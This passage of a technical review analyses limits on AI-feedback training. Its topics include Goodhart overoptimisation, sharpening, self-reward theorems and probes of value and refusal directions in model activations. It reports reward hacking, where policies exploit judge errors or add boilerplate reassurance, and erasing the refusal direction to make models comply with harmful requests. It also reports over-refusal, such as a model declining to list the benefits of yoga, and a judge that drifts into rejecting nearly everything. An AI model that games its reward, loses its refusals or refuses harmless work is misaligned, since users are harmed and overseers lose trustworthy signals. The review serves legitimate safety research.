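The term with $\alpha$ is the square-root gain derived above, and the term with $\beta$ is the damage from optimising too hard. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted results at 60,000. Larger reward models gave better gold scores. Quality can therefore rise with the judge's size because a larger judge withstands more optimisation despite its errors. Young's corollary gives a different reason.

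These models were small by current standards, but the set-up closely resembles AI feedback with a separate reward model, with the gold model as the judge. A policy can overoptimise against the reward model until the judge would rate its answers lower. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods like DPO, from which Young derives the effect of training.

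The worst possible damage depends on the tails of the error distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence while its answers are no better than before. It does this by giving slightly more probability to a few answers with enormous errors. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in a thousand answers raises the average error by more than 10, with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Raising the average of a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 by 10 would take 50 nats.

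If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the result reverses, and true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that whether excessive optimisation is harmful or merely useless depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy used the best sequence from this search 1% of the time, it would gain only 0.026 in reward while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely for those models, although the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

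Light tails are not enough if the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality $V$ is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is unbiased at every level of quality. But if a developer raises the minimum score for keeping an answer from 1 to 3, the average quality of the kept answers falls from 0.74 to 0.34, because most of the very high scores belong to middling answers with large errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of average quality for extreme thresholds. The calculation gives 1, so average quality is still bounded. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains the fall that Gao's team observed. Correlation alone need not cause this failure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classes the case where quality and error are jointly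 normal as benign even when they are correlated.

Anthropic's overtrained models, which gave boilerplate reassurance, fit the same pattern. A comforting phrase may well go with harmlessness among ordinary answers, so rewarding it barely lowers a correlation measured at the start of training. Rewarding it becomes an error when the policy adds the phrase to every answer. So a high $\rho$ in the starting policy's answers does not guarantee a high $\rho$ in the answers that training produces. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the argument to its extreme, giving conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective brings about catastrophe, while the right limit on its capabilities yields valuable outcomes.

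A curve that flattens or turns down during AI feedback is therefore weak evidence for an encoding ceiling. Young's model with normally distributed qualities predicts a lower slope and no turning point.

### Poor encoding or poor prompting

Even with well-behaved errors, $\rho$ describes only the ideal judge. For a real one, let $\theta$ now be the angle between the constitution's direction $v_c$ and the true value direction $v^*$. If the coordinates of $h$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as Young's main text assumes, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is

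$$r = \rho\cos\theta$$

This product follows from the assumptions, though Young does not write it out. It replaces $\rho$ in the formula for AI feedback's gain. The $\kappa$ introduced earlier is the highest $\cos\theta$ that any wording achieves.

The two factors can differ greatly. Take $\rho = 0.9$ and $\cos\theta = 0.6$, so that $r = 0.54$. A perfect prompt would raise $r$ by 0.36, to 0.90, while a perfect encoding with the same prompt would raise it by only 0.06, to 0.60. A developer who tried to fix this judge's mistakes by switching to a model with better representations would gain very little unless the new model also responded better to the prompt.

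Published results usually report agreement on pairs, which has a simple relation to $r$ when scores and qualities are jointly normal. The difference in score and the difference in quality between two answers then also have correlation $r$. After rescaling, they are the readings of a circular cloud of points along two directions separated by the angle $\arccos r$. The judge ranks a pair wrongly when the two readings have opposite signs, which happens for a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the points. Hence

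$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The judge in the example agrees with true quality on 68% of pairs. A perfect prompt would raise this to 86%, and a perfect encoding would raise it to 70%. But a judge with $\rho = 0.54$ and an ideal prompt would also agree on 68% of pairs, and better wording would not help that judge. We can therefore calculate only the product of the two factors from the agreement rate, not either factor separately. Disagreement among the people who label the pairs lowers measured agreement further and makes both factors look worse than they are.

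Young's explanation of why judging beats generating assumes that prompts keep $\cos\theta$ close to 1 (0.95 in the paper's toy example). The gap between verdicts and probes on LLMBar shows that this assumption can fail badly. Young also notes that larger judges give better results, which the theory attributes to a higher $\rho$. But a larger model may instead follow the constitution more closely, which would raise $\cos\theta$ and leave $\rho$ unchanged.

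### Training changes the representation

In the derivation, training changes the direction $w$ but not the vectors $h$. In practice, training a language model usually changes weights in many of the layers that compute $h$. The encoding quality $\rho$ is therefore specific to one checkpoint, and it may be higher or lower after training.

Within a single round, the bound on the judge still holds despite this objection, because the judge's verdicts come from the old representation. The bound on the policy is less secure, because a policy that has learned new features no longer has to separate good answers from bad by a direction in the old space. If that policy becomes the next judge, the next round has a different ceiling. Experiments would have to show whether training changes $\rho$ in this way, but one might suspect that it cannot raise $\rho$ at all, since it adds no new information about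 values.

### What the data processing inequality forbids

That suspicion rests on the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be what people value, $D$ the pretraining text and $Z$ the trained model. If the model learns about $X$ only through the text, the inequality gives

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Further training on the model's own output cannot raise $I(X;Z)$ either.

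But mutual information does not measure how well a model behaves. A judge that always picks the worse answer carries as much information about quality as one that always picks the better answer, because anyone who knew it was always wrong could reverse its verdicts. The inequality therefore permits turning the first judge into the second, which would be an enormous improvement.

Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In principle, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a real reader learns almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. The paper defines usable information as the reduction in prediction error that a restricted set of predictors can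 achieve. Computation such as decryption can increase usable information, though the inequality still holds for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly says that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Xu and colleagues show that when the predictors are linear, usable information equals the variance that a linear regression explains, which is $\rho^2\sigma_S^2$ in Young's notation. Encoding quality is therefore a measure of usable information, and the data processing inequality does not stop it from rising. Suppose an answer's quality is the product of two independent normal coordinates of $h$. No linear reading correlates with the product, so $\rho = 0$. A layer that multiplies the two coordinates and stores the result as a third makes $\rho = 1$ without adding any information about the world. *Bridging Functional and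 Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) warns that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of information of which little is usable. A low $\rho$ may therefore mean that the model has the information in a form that is hard to read linearly.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related measure for training data. Among programs that run within a time limit, the measure uses the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and what it leaves unexplained. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract. The paper's examples include AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength from simple rules, without using human games.

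AlphaZero shows that a model can learn without outside data, but the comparison with values is imperfect. The rules of chess determine who won each game, so AlphaZero's training signal is correct, whereas a model that judges its own answers for harm has no such rules to check them against. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity does not indicate whether the extracted structure is useful for a particular task. A model could get steadily better at predicting its own verdicts, including the wrong ones.

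Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, defend the pessimistic reading. They argue that a model trained only on its own output can at best keep the information it has about a task, and in practice loses some because samples are finite and optimisation is imperfect. Lasting improvement requires an external signal $E$, and in one round the model can gain at most $I(X;E \mid Z)$, the information the signal adds to what the model already knows. They report a judge that inferred its own criteria and was trained repeatedly on its earlier outputs. It became harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it judged stayed the same.

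Their inequality is sound, but it doesn't imply that performance must fall, because a model can lose some information and still make better use of the rest. The example of the drifting judge is more persuasive than the theorem, since a judge with no fixed standard has nothing to correct its errors. Li and colleagues count constitutions among the stable references that keep a process open to outside information. Self-generated preference training fits that description only partly, because the direction that a fixed text activates in the model can drift once the policy becomes the next judge. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge avoids this drift. But by Li and colleagues' criterion, the only information its verdicts can add to what the starting model already held is what people supplied through the constitution and the requests.

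That contribution is small in bits but can have a large effect. In the linear model, one bit distinguishes $v^*$ from its opposite, and that bit determines whether training makes the model safer or more harmful. The choice of requests also matters because it affects which answers the policy produces, and therefore the covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$. Requests written to provoke harm draw out both harmful and harmless answers for the judge to separate, while answers to recipe questions would differ very little in harmfulness. Developers add more information when they use human ratings to decide which run to keep. Someone who tries ten constitutions and releases the model that people like best adds at most about 3.3 bits of human feedback through that choice.

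## Theories that place the limit outside the representation

The encoding ceiling is a limit on how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones. But a judge also cannot reward an answer that the policy never produces. Young's model leaves out this second limit by assuming that training reaches the ideal policy, as if developers had unlimited samples. Other theories explain why self-improvement stops without referring to representations.

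### Sharpening and coverage

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats self-improvement as a search problem. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known or expected. A model may therefore rate an answer highly but rarely write it. Sharpening trains the model to concentrate probability on such answers, so that it doesn't have to search for them.

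The rating can come from any score that the model computes for itself, including its response to a judging prompt. For their theorems, Huang and colleagues use the simplest option, which is the answer's log-probability under the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

With this reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$. As the penalty weakens, nearly all the probability moves to the starting model's most likely answer, $y^*(x)$.

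Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has 49 possible answers to the wifi request. One is a refusal, with probability 4%, and the other 48 recommend apps in different words, with probability 2% each. The refusal is the most likely single answer, but the model recommends an app 96% of the time. Training with $\beta = 1$ squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the refusal becomes four times as likely as any one app answer and its share rises to 7.7%. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises them to the 11th power instead, and the refusal's share rises to 98%.

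In practice, developers have to find the refusal by sampling. One method draws $N$ answers to each request, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on it. The probability that the samples include the refusal is $1 - 0.96^N$, which is 34% for 10 samples, 87% for 50 and 98% for 100. If the model spread its probability over ten times as many answers, with 0.4% for the refusal and 0.2% for each app answer, reaching the same chances would take about ten times as many samples.

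Huang and colleagues capture this cost in the coverage coefficient, an average over requests:

$$C = E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

It is 25 for the wifi request and 250 for the thinner version. A few difficult requests can dominate the average. If the best answer has a probability of 0.5 on 99 requests and 0.0001 on one, $C$ is about 102, and that one request contributes 100 of it. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. Coverage requirements become much weaker if developers accept answers that are nearly as likely as the best one.

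The main theorem counts a request as a success if the trained model gives $y^*(x)$ a probability above one half. At that point, greedy decoding, which always writes the most likely next token, is certain to produce $y^*(x)$. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of requests on which training may fail, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of models that training chooses among. In the worst case, any method that learns only from sampled answers and their probabilities needs a total number of samples of at least about

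$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Fine-tuning on the most probable of $N$ samples comes close to this minimum. Halving the failure rate thus takes about four times the samples, although a variant that draws more answers only for the requests that need them reduces this to about twice.

Exploration can sometimes overcome poor coverage, however. Huang and colleagues also analyse reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a vector of features, as Young assumes, the number of samples this method needs grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. It does not depend on the coverage coefficient $C$, which can grow exponentially with the dimensions. The result requires the most likely answer to be clearly more likely than the next, because answers with almost equal probabilities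 have almost equal rewards and are hard to separate with reinforcement learning.

"Improvement" in these theorems means agreement with the starting model's most likely answer, which may be a bad one. In the wifi example, suppose the 4% answer recommends an app and the other 48 answers, at 2% each, are refusals. The model refuses 96% of the time before training, but the same training teaches it to recommend the app. Huang and colleagues treat the link between likelihood and quality as a separate empirical hypothesis, which they tested on reasoning tasks.

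Young uses sharpening to explain tasks with a verifiable correct answer, and the encoding account to explain values. The theorems do not support this division, because the likelihood reward is defined without reference to correctness. In Young's linear model, a likelihood reward acts like a constitution with direction $w$, so training lengthens $w$ without turning it towards the value direction. In Young's toy example, the cosine with the value direction is 0.1 for $w$ and 0.95 for the constitution's direction. By the gain formula for normally distributed qualities, the judge with the constitution would achieve 9.5 times as much improvement as the likelihood reward for the same KL divergence. Similar gains in harmlessness from likelihood and a constitution would therefore be evidence against Young's account of why judging helps.

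Coverage still matters when a constitution supplies the reward. If a policy gives a harmless answer once in 10,000 samples, developers who draw 50 will almost never show that answer to the judge, and a judge that represents human values better will not help.

Sharpening relies on verification being easier than generation, which *Position* also treats as the condition for AI feedback to work. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) uses the same asymmetry to explain why reinforcement learning often beats direct fine-tuning on preference data. When the verifier is simpler than the generator, a reward model is relatively easy to learn. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, so it needs less data. This explanation gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to do better when judging an answer is as complex as writing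 it.

### Repeated rounds of self-reward

The sharpening theorems use a reward fixed by the starting model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study what happens when each trained model supplies the reward for the next round:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

In each round, the current model generates pairs of answers, and a variant of DPO fits a new model to the differences in reward. With ideal training, every round raises the answers' probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. For $\beta = 1$, the refusal's share in the first wifi example rises from 4% to 7.7%, 25%, 84% and 99.9% over four rounds. This ideal update never changes the most likely answer and only makes the model more confident in it.

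Fu and colleagues measure confidence by the policy condition number $\kappa_t$, which is the coverage coefficient computed for the current model instead of the starting one. A high value means that the model gives even its favourite answers little probability. Their first theorem concerns a single round with $n$ training examples. Failure means that the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, the share of requests that fail is at least of the order of

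$$\left(\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, no algorithm can make one round reliable on such a problem.

The second theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each. The share of requests on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is no more than the order of

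$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any request in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are positive and that the ideal policy is among the models that training can return. The term $B_T$, which depends on $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as rounds are added. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.04$, each extra round divides it by about 4.6.

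From this, Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start and that the remaining error does not depend on the starting model. The definition of $c$ undermines the second conclusion, because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, which makes $1/c$ at least $\kappa_0$. The term that vanishes with repetition is therefore never larger than the one that remains, so repetition can at most halve the stated bound. With $\kappa_0 = 25$ and $c = 0.04$, $A + B_T$ falls from 10 after one round to 6.1 after two and approaches 5. If the starting model is very unsure about even one request, the bound stays high however many rounds follow. Actual training could do better than the bound, but the theorem does not show that it does.

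The theorem also does not establish whether the favourite answers are good by human values. A model that always explained how to get into the neighbour's wifi would count as a complete success, because it would give its favourite answer a probability of 1. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", and describe a later stage of efficient learning, but they still measure success there by the model's confidence in its own favourite answer. They also describe the process as a safeguard against collapse, in which a flawed model amplifies its own biases. The theorem rules out a loss of confidence, but a bias in the favourite answers can survive, and the ideal update strengthens it.

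A judge with a constitution could behave differently, because the text of the principle could lead it to prefer an answer that the model seldom writes. Further argument is needed to show that the guarantees hold in that case.

### The solver–verifier gap

Another approach attributes improvement to the judge's advantage over the policy. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) call the model a solver when it writes an answer and a verifier when it selects one. The model samples 16 answers, scores each for correctness or quality, discards those below a threshold, and selects the remaining answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Training then makes the selected answers more likely. The training signal therefore combines the model's judgment of the answers with the probability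 it assigns them.

Let $U_s$ be the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer and $U_v$ that of a selected answer. Lower values count as greater capability. The gap is $G = U_s - U_v$, and the theory assumes that it drives both quantities down:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha_s E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\alpha_v E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

Time $t$ is in epochs, or passes through the training requests. The constants $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_v$ are the rates at which the solver and the verifier respond, with the solver responding faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially, at rate $k(\alpha_s - \alpha_v)$, until it reaches $b/k$. The driving term $E$ is then zero and improvement stops. The solver's final value is

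$$U_{s,\infty} = \frac{\alpha_s U_{v,0} - \alpha_v U_{s,0} + \alpha_s b/k}{\alpha_s - \alpha_v}$$

For example, if the solver starts at 40 nats and the verifier at 30, with $\alpha_s = 0.3$, $\alpha_v = 0.1$, $k = 1$ and $b = 2$, the gap falls from 10 to 2, and the solver ends at 28 and the verifier at 26. If the verifier started at 28 instead, the solver would end at 25. If the verifier started at 30 but did not improve during training ($\alpha_v = 0$), the solver would end at 32, 2 nats above the verifier.

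The formula also implies, implausibly, that a solver that starts worse, at 42 instead of 40, ends better, at 27 instead of 28, if everything else stays the same. In practice the other constants would probably differ too. Sun and colleagues fitted a solver rate of 146 for a model with little training beyond pretraining and 16 for a fully trained version of the same architecture. They chose a simple form for the equations and fitted it to training curves, rather than deriving it from how neural networks learn. The formula may therefore help predict where one training run will level off, but it is a poor guide to which of two models has the higher limit.

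This theory again uses the model's confidence as the measure of its capability. Solver uncertainty and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated for most of the models and tasks that Sun and colleagues tested. On the MATH benchmark, the correlation was −0.98 for the small model Phi-4-mini but about 0.2 for Phi-3.5-mini. After several epochs, Phi-3.5-mini's uncertainty and accuracy fell together, possibly because it was learning from wrong answers to which it assigned high probability. An exponential curve can fit such a model's uncertainty without predicting its accuracy.

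The gap may close because training makes the model's answers more alike. Sun and colleagues measured how often at least one of $K$ sampled answers was correct. Training raised this rate for small $K$ but slightly lowered it for large $K$, so the model gave some correct answers more often and became less likely to give others. This sharpening can therefore reduce the range of correct answers that later rounds depend on.

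Sun and colleagues propose raising the limit with a better verifier. They tested this by replacing some of the answers Llama-3.2-3B had selected for itself with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Llama's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 49.2% with self-improvement alone to an average of 52.5%. On GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems, DeepSeek's answers were no more accurate than the ones Llama had selected, and Llama's accuracy went from 88.7% to 87.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit any account in which better training answers produce a better model.

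### How to tell the limits apart

| Account | What counts as improvement | What would raise the limit | Evidence for this limit over the encoding ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding ceiling (Young) | Higher true quality | A judge that encodes values better | Not applicable |
| Sharpening (Huang and colleagues) | More probability on the answer the starting model rates highest | More samples, exploration, or a policy that gives good answers more often | People choosing from the same samples do hardly better than the judge |
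| Repeated self-reward (Fu and colleagues) | More confidence in the model's own favourite answer | More examples per round, or a more confident starting model | Confidence rises without quality, and adding a constitution restores progress |
| Solver–verifier gap (Sun and colleagues) | Lower uncertainty | A better verifier at the start, or outside answers | Progress stops while probes still separate good answers from bad, and more varied samples restart it |

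Comparing the judge with people is the most direct of these tests. Developers could draw 50 answers to each request from the trained policy and have both the judge and careful human annotators pick the best. If the annotators find much better answers than the judge does, the cause is encoding or elicitation, and a probe on the judge's activations could help distinguish the two. If the annotators do no better and all 50 answers are mediocre, the policy lacks coverage, and a better judge would not help until the policy produced better answers.

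Testing larger models does less to separate the accounts when the policy is its own judge, because all four could predict a better result. A larger model may encode values better, but it may also give good answers more often, be more confident in them and have a wider gap between judging and writing. Enlarging only the judge is more informative because the policy's initial coverage stays the same. Lee and colleagues' results with larger judges therefore suggest that the judge was a limiting factor in their experiments.

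## What measurements inside models show

Lee and colleagues' results don't show why smaller judges did worse than larger ones. The smaller judges may have represented quality poorly, or represented it well but failed to use it in their verdicts. To investigate this, researchers have looked for directions in models' activations that correspond to values, and have compared judges' verdicts with what probes can read from the same judges' activations.

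### Refusal as a direction

Young's conjecture that values occupy only a few directions draws on research into refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. Doing this at many layers and token positions gave many candidates, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions. To erase this direction, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat r$, they replaced every activation $x$ with

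$$x' = x - \hat r\,\langle \hat r, x\rangle$$

which has no component along $\hat r$. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then often complied. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These interventions show that one direction can control a safety behaviour, but they are less direct evidence for a value direction in Young's sense. The refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas Young's $v^*$ separates better answers from worse ones. The refusal direction also controls what the model writes, which makes it more like the generation direction $w$. All 13 models had already been through safety training, so the experiments cannot show that the direction came from pretraining, as Young's explanation requires.

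In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after, and split the change into perpendicular components ordered by size. A few components accounted for most of the change. When the model learned from examples of refusals, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the number needed peaked around the 20th layer. In the later layers, the largest component and a trained probe both predicted refusals with high accuracy.

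The smaller components had narrower roles. One responded to words like "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", which jailbreakers use to disguise a request. Another responded to the cheerful opening that some jailbreakers tell the model to use. Some components that were almost perpendicular to the probe's direction also predicted refusal, so Pan and colleagues regard the probe as a blend of several features.

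The model may represent values in more directions than these few components. Pan and colleagues point out that their method misses features the model already had, such as the recognition of toxic content, because training has no need to change them. The experiment bears more directly on Young's assumption that training does not change the vectors $h$, because in this case it did.

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is also one of many. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports further directions that control refusal almost independently, so erasing one barely changes the model's activations along the others. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, for lack of ability and because a request is too vague.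 Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off, with the model refusing more harmless requests as it refuses more harmful ones.

Young's account can accommodate several directions if quality is a weighted sum of the readings along them, because that sum is itself a reading along a single direction. The linear model fails when features interact. For example, a fictional frame may make a violent scene acceptable but not working instructions for a weapon. A probe that gives "fictional" one fixed weight will then score one of the two wrongly.

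### Harmfulness without refusal

Young's explanation requires that a model encode harm separately from its decision to refuse, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides some evidence that models do. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful at its last token, and by whether the model refuses at the fixed tokens. Harmfulness and refusal do not always coincide. Removing the fixed tokens reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. In a task designed to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, steering along one had the opposite effect to steering along the other.

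*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, notes that a model's activations may still mark a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. The model then has information about harm that its answer does not use, and Young expects AI feedback to help in that situation. But the finding is about how trained chat models interpret requests. Safety training also covers harm more thoroughly than other values, so models may encode those other values less well.

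### Directions for other values

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied ten values, including honesty, privacy, fairness and autonomy, in five open models. They wrote requests that set two values against each other. For example, a request for help knocking down a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In the main experiments, they used a system prompt to tell the model which value to put first. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each of the two values, and they trained a linear probe to predict the difference between the scores.

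Each pair of values thus produced one direction. Che and Wu found the axis that best captured all these directions and gave each value a position on it, so that the distances between values matched the directions as closely as possible. These positions let them build a direction for a pair without using any of that pair's labels. In an invented example, if privacy is 0.5 above helpfulness and honesty is 0.3 above helpfulness, then privacy is 0.2 above honesty, which gives a predictor for conflicts between privacy and honesty.

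A predictor's AUROC is the probability that it assigns a higher risk of violation to a randomly chosen answer that violates the stated priority than to a randomly chosen answer that respects it. Guessing gives 0.5. The constructed directions averaged between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. They did almost as well as directions trained on the same pair of values when the pair included helpfulness or autonomy, but did worse when both values were protective, such as fairness and privacy.

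The constructed directions also changed behaviour. For each of eight pairs, Che and Wu pushed Qwen2.5-7B's activations both ways along the constructed direction. This changed the difference between Kimi's two scores by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions trained on the pair and 3.2 for random directions. Some constructions failed when few pairs connected the values. When privacy appeared in only one of ten pairs, the predicted order of honesty and privacy was wrong in 88% of resampled datasets for Qwen2.5-14B.

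The shared axis mainly contrasts helpfulness and autonomy with the protective values. It kept most of its predictive power after Che and Wu removed a refusal direction, so it captures more than refusal. But the trade-offs in Young's theory depend on the angle between two values' own directions, which this experiment cannot measure. The probes learned only the difference between the two values' scores, so they treated an answer that served both values well the same as one that served neither. The scores also came from a model, Kimi, so the probes predict its judgments and not necessarily people's.

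Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring those angles, because they computed a separate direction for each of their 66 values. One of their methods subtracts the average activation for answers that oppose a value from the average for answers that support it. The correlation of 0.45 mentioned earlier is a rank correlation across pairs of values. It measures how well the similarity of two values' directions predicts how training on one value affects the model's adherence to the other. It does not measure how well the model encodes either value, so a model could encode every value poorly and still have a high correlation.

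Comparing the activations with the 0.05 figure for written descriptions of the values overstates what the activations add, because much of their advantage came from having examples of the behaviour. When Liu and colleagues gave the same text-embedding model examples instead of descriptions, its predictions improved substantially, although the best activation-based methods still predicted better.

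In Young's formula for several values, if training on value $j$ uses the direction $v^*_j$, then value $i$ changes by $\lambda\langle \Sigma_w v^*_j, v^*_i\rangle$, which stays the same when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. The formula therefore predicts that training for honesty helps fairness as much as training for fairness helps honesty. Liu and colleagues calculate that no symmetric measure could have a correlation above 0.89 with the effects they observed. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the correlation $c$ between each effect and its reverse satisfies $\sqrt{(1+c)/2} = 0.89$, so $c$ is about 0.58. The side effects of training are therefore only partly symmetric. Some of the asymmetry may come from the scale, since Liu and colleagues expressed each improvement as a share of the gap that remained before training.

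The pattern of similarity between values was much the same across the four models and both training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. This fits Young's view that models get their representations of values from pretraining text, since models share much of that text. It also suggests that models from different developers may share errors. If they do, using another company's model as the judge would correct fewer mistakes than one might hope.

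Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values each. They then inserted an answer into the conversation that violated those values and checked whether the model went along with it. Models trained on sets with more similar directions resisted better. The rank correlation between similarity and resistance was 0.43, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 when similarity was measured from text descriptions. This supports Young's argument that several values are easier to improve at once when their directions are similar.

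### Verdicts compared with probes

The experiments on value directions do not measure how well a judge could separate good answers from bad ones, but Mukherjee and Sitaram come closer to doing so. They ran 50 judges from 21 model families on eight benchmarks of paired answers with human labels. They averaged both the verdicts and the activations over the two answer orders, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the point where the verdict was due.

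The formula that relates agreement on pairs to correlation can be turned around to give

$$r = \sin\!\big(\pi(\text{agreement} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The table applies it to the averages over the 50 judges. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe | Verdict as $r$ | Probe as $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
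| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| hh-rlhf | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

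The correlations are rough illustrations because the formula assumes that scores and qualities are normally distributed and that labels contain no errors. Benchmarks also select their pairs, often for difficulty, so the figures do not describe the answers that a policy would produce in training.

If we nevertheless treat the probe's correlation as $\rho$, dividing the verdict's correlation by it gives an estimate of $\cos\theta$. The estimate is 0.81 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and 0.75 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares answers for safety. A perfect prompt would raise the correlation on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.33 to 0.45, and the remaining gap between 0.45 and 1 would be due to poor encoding, noisy labels or a weak probe. On this reading, elicitation accounts for less than half of the shortfall on PKU-SafeRLHF but most of it on LLMBar.

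Across the eight benchmarks, the probe's lead over the judge's raw verdict tends to be larger where length alone predicts the label better (rank correlation 0.90), which raises the suspicion that the probes learned about length. That suspicion is largely justified on RewardBench 2, where surface features alone predict 98% of the labels. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of those features, the probe beat a control trained on shuffled labels by only 8.6 points.

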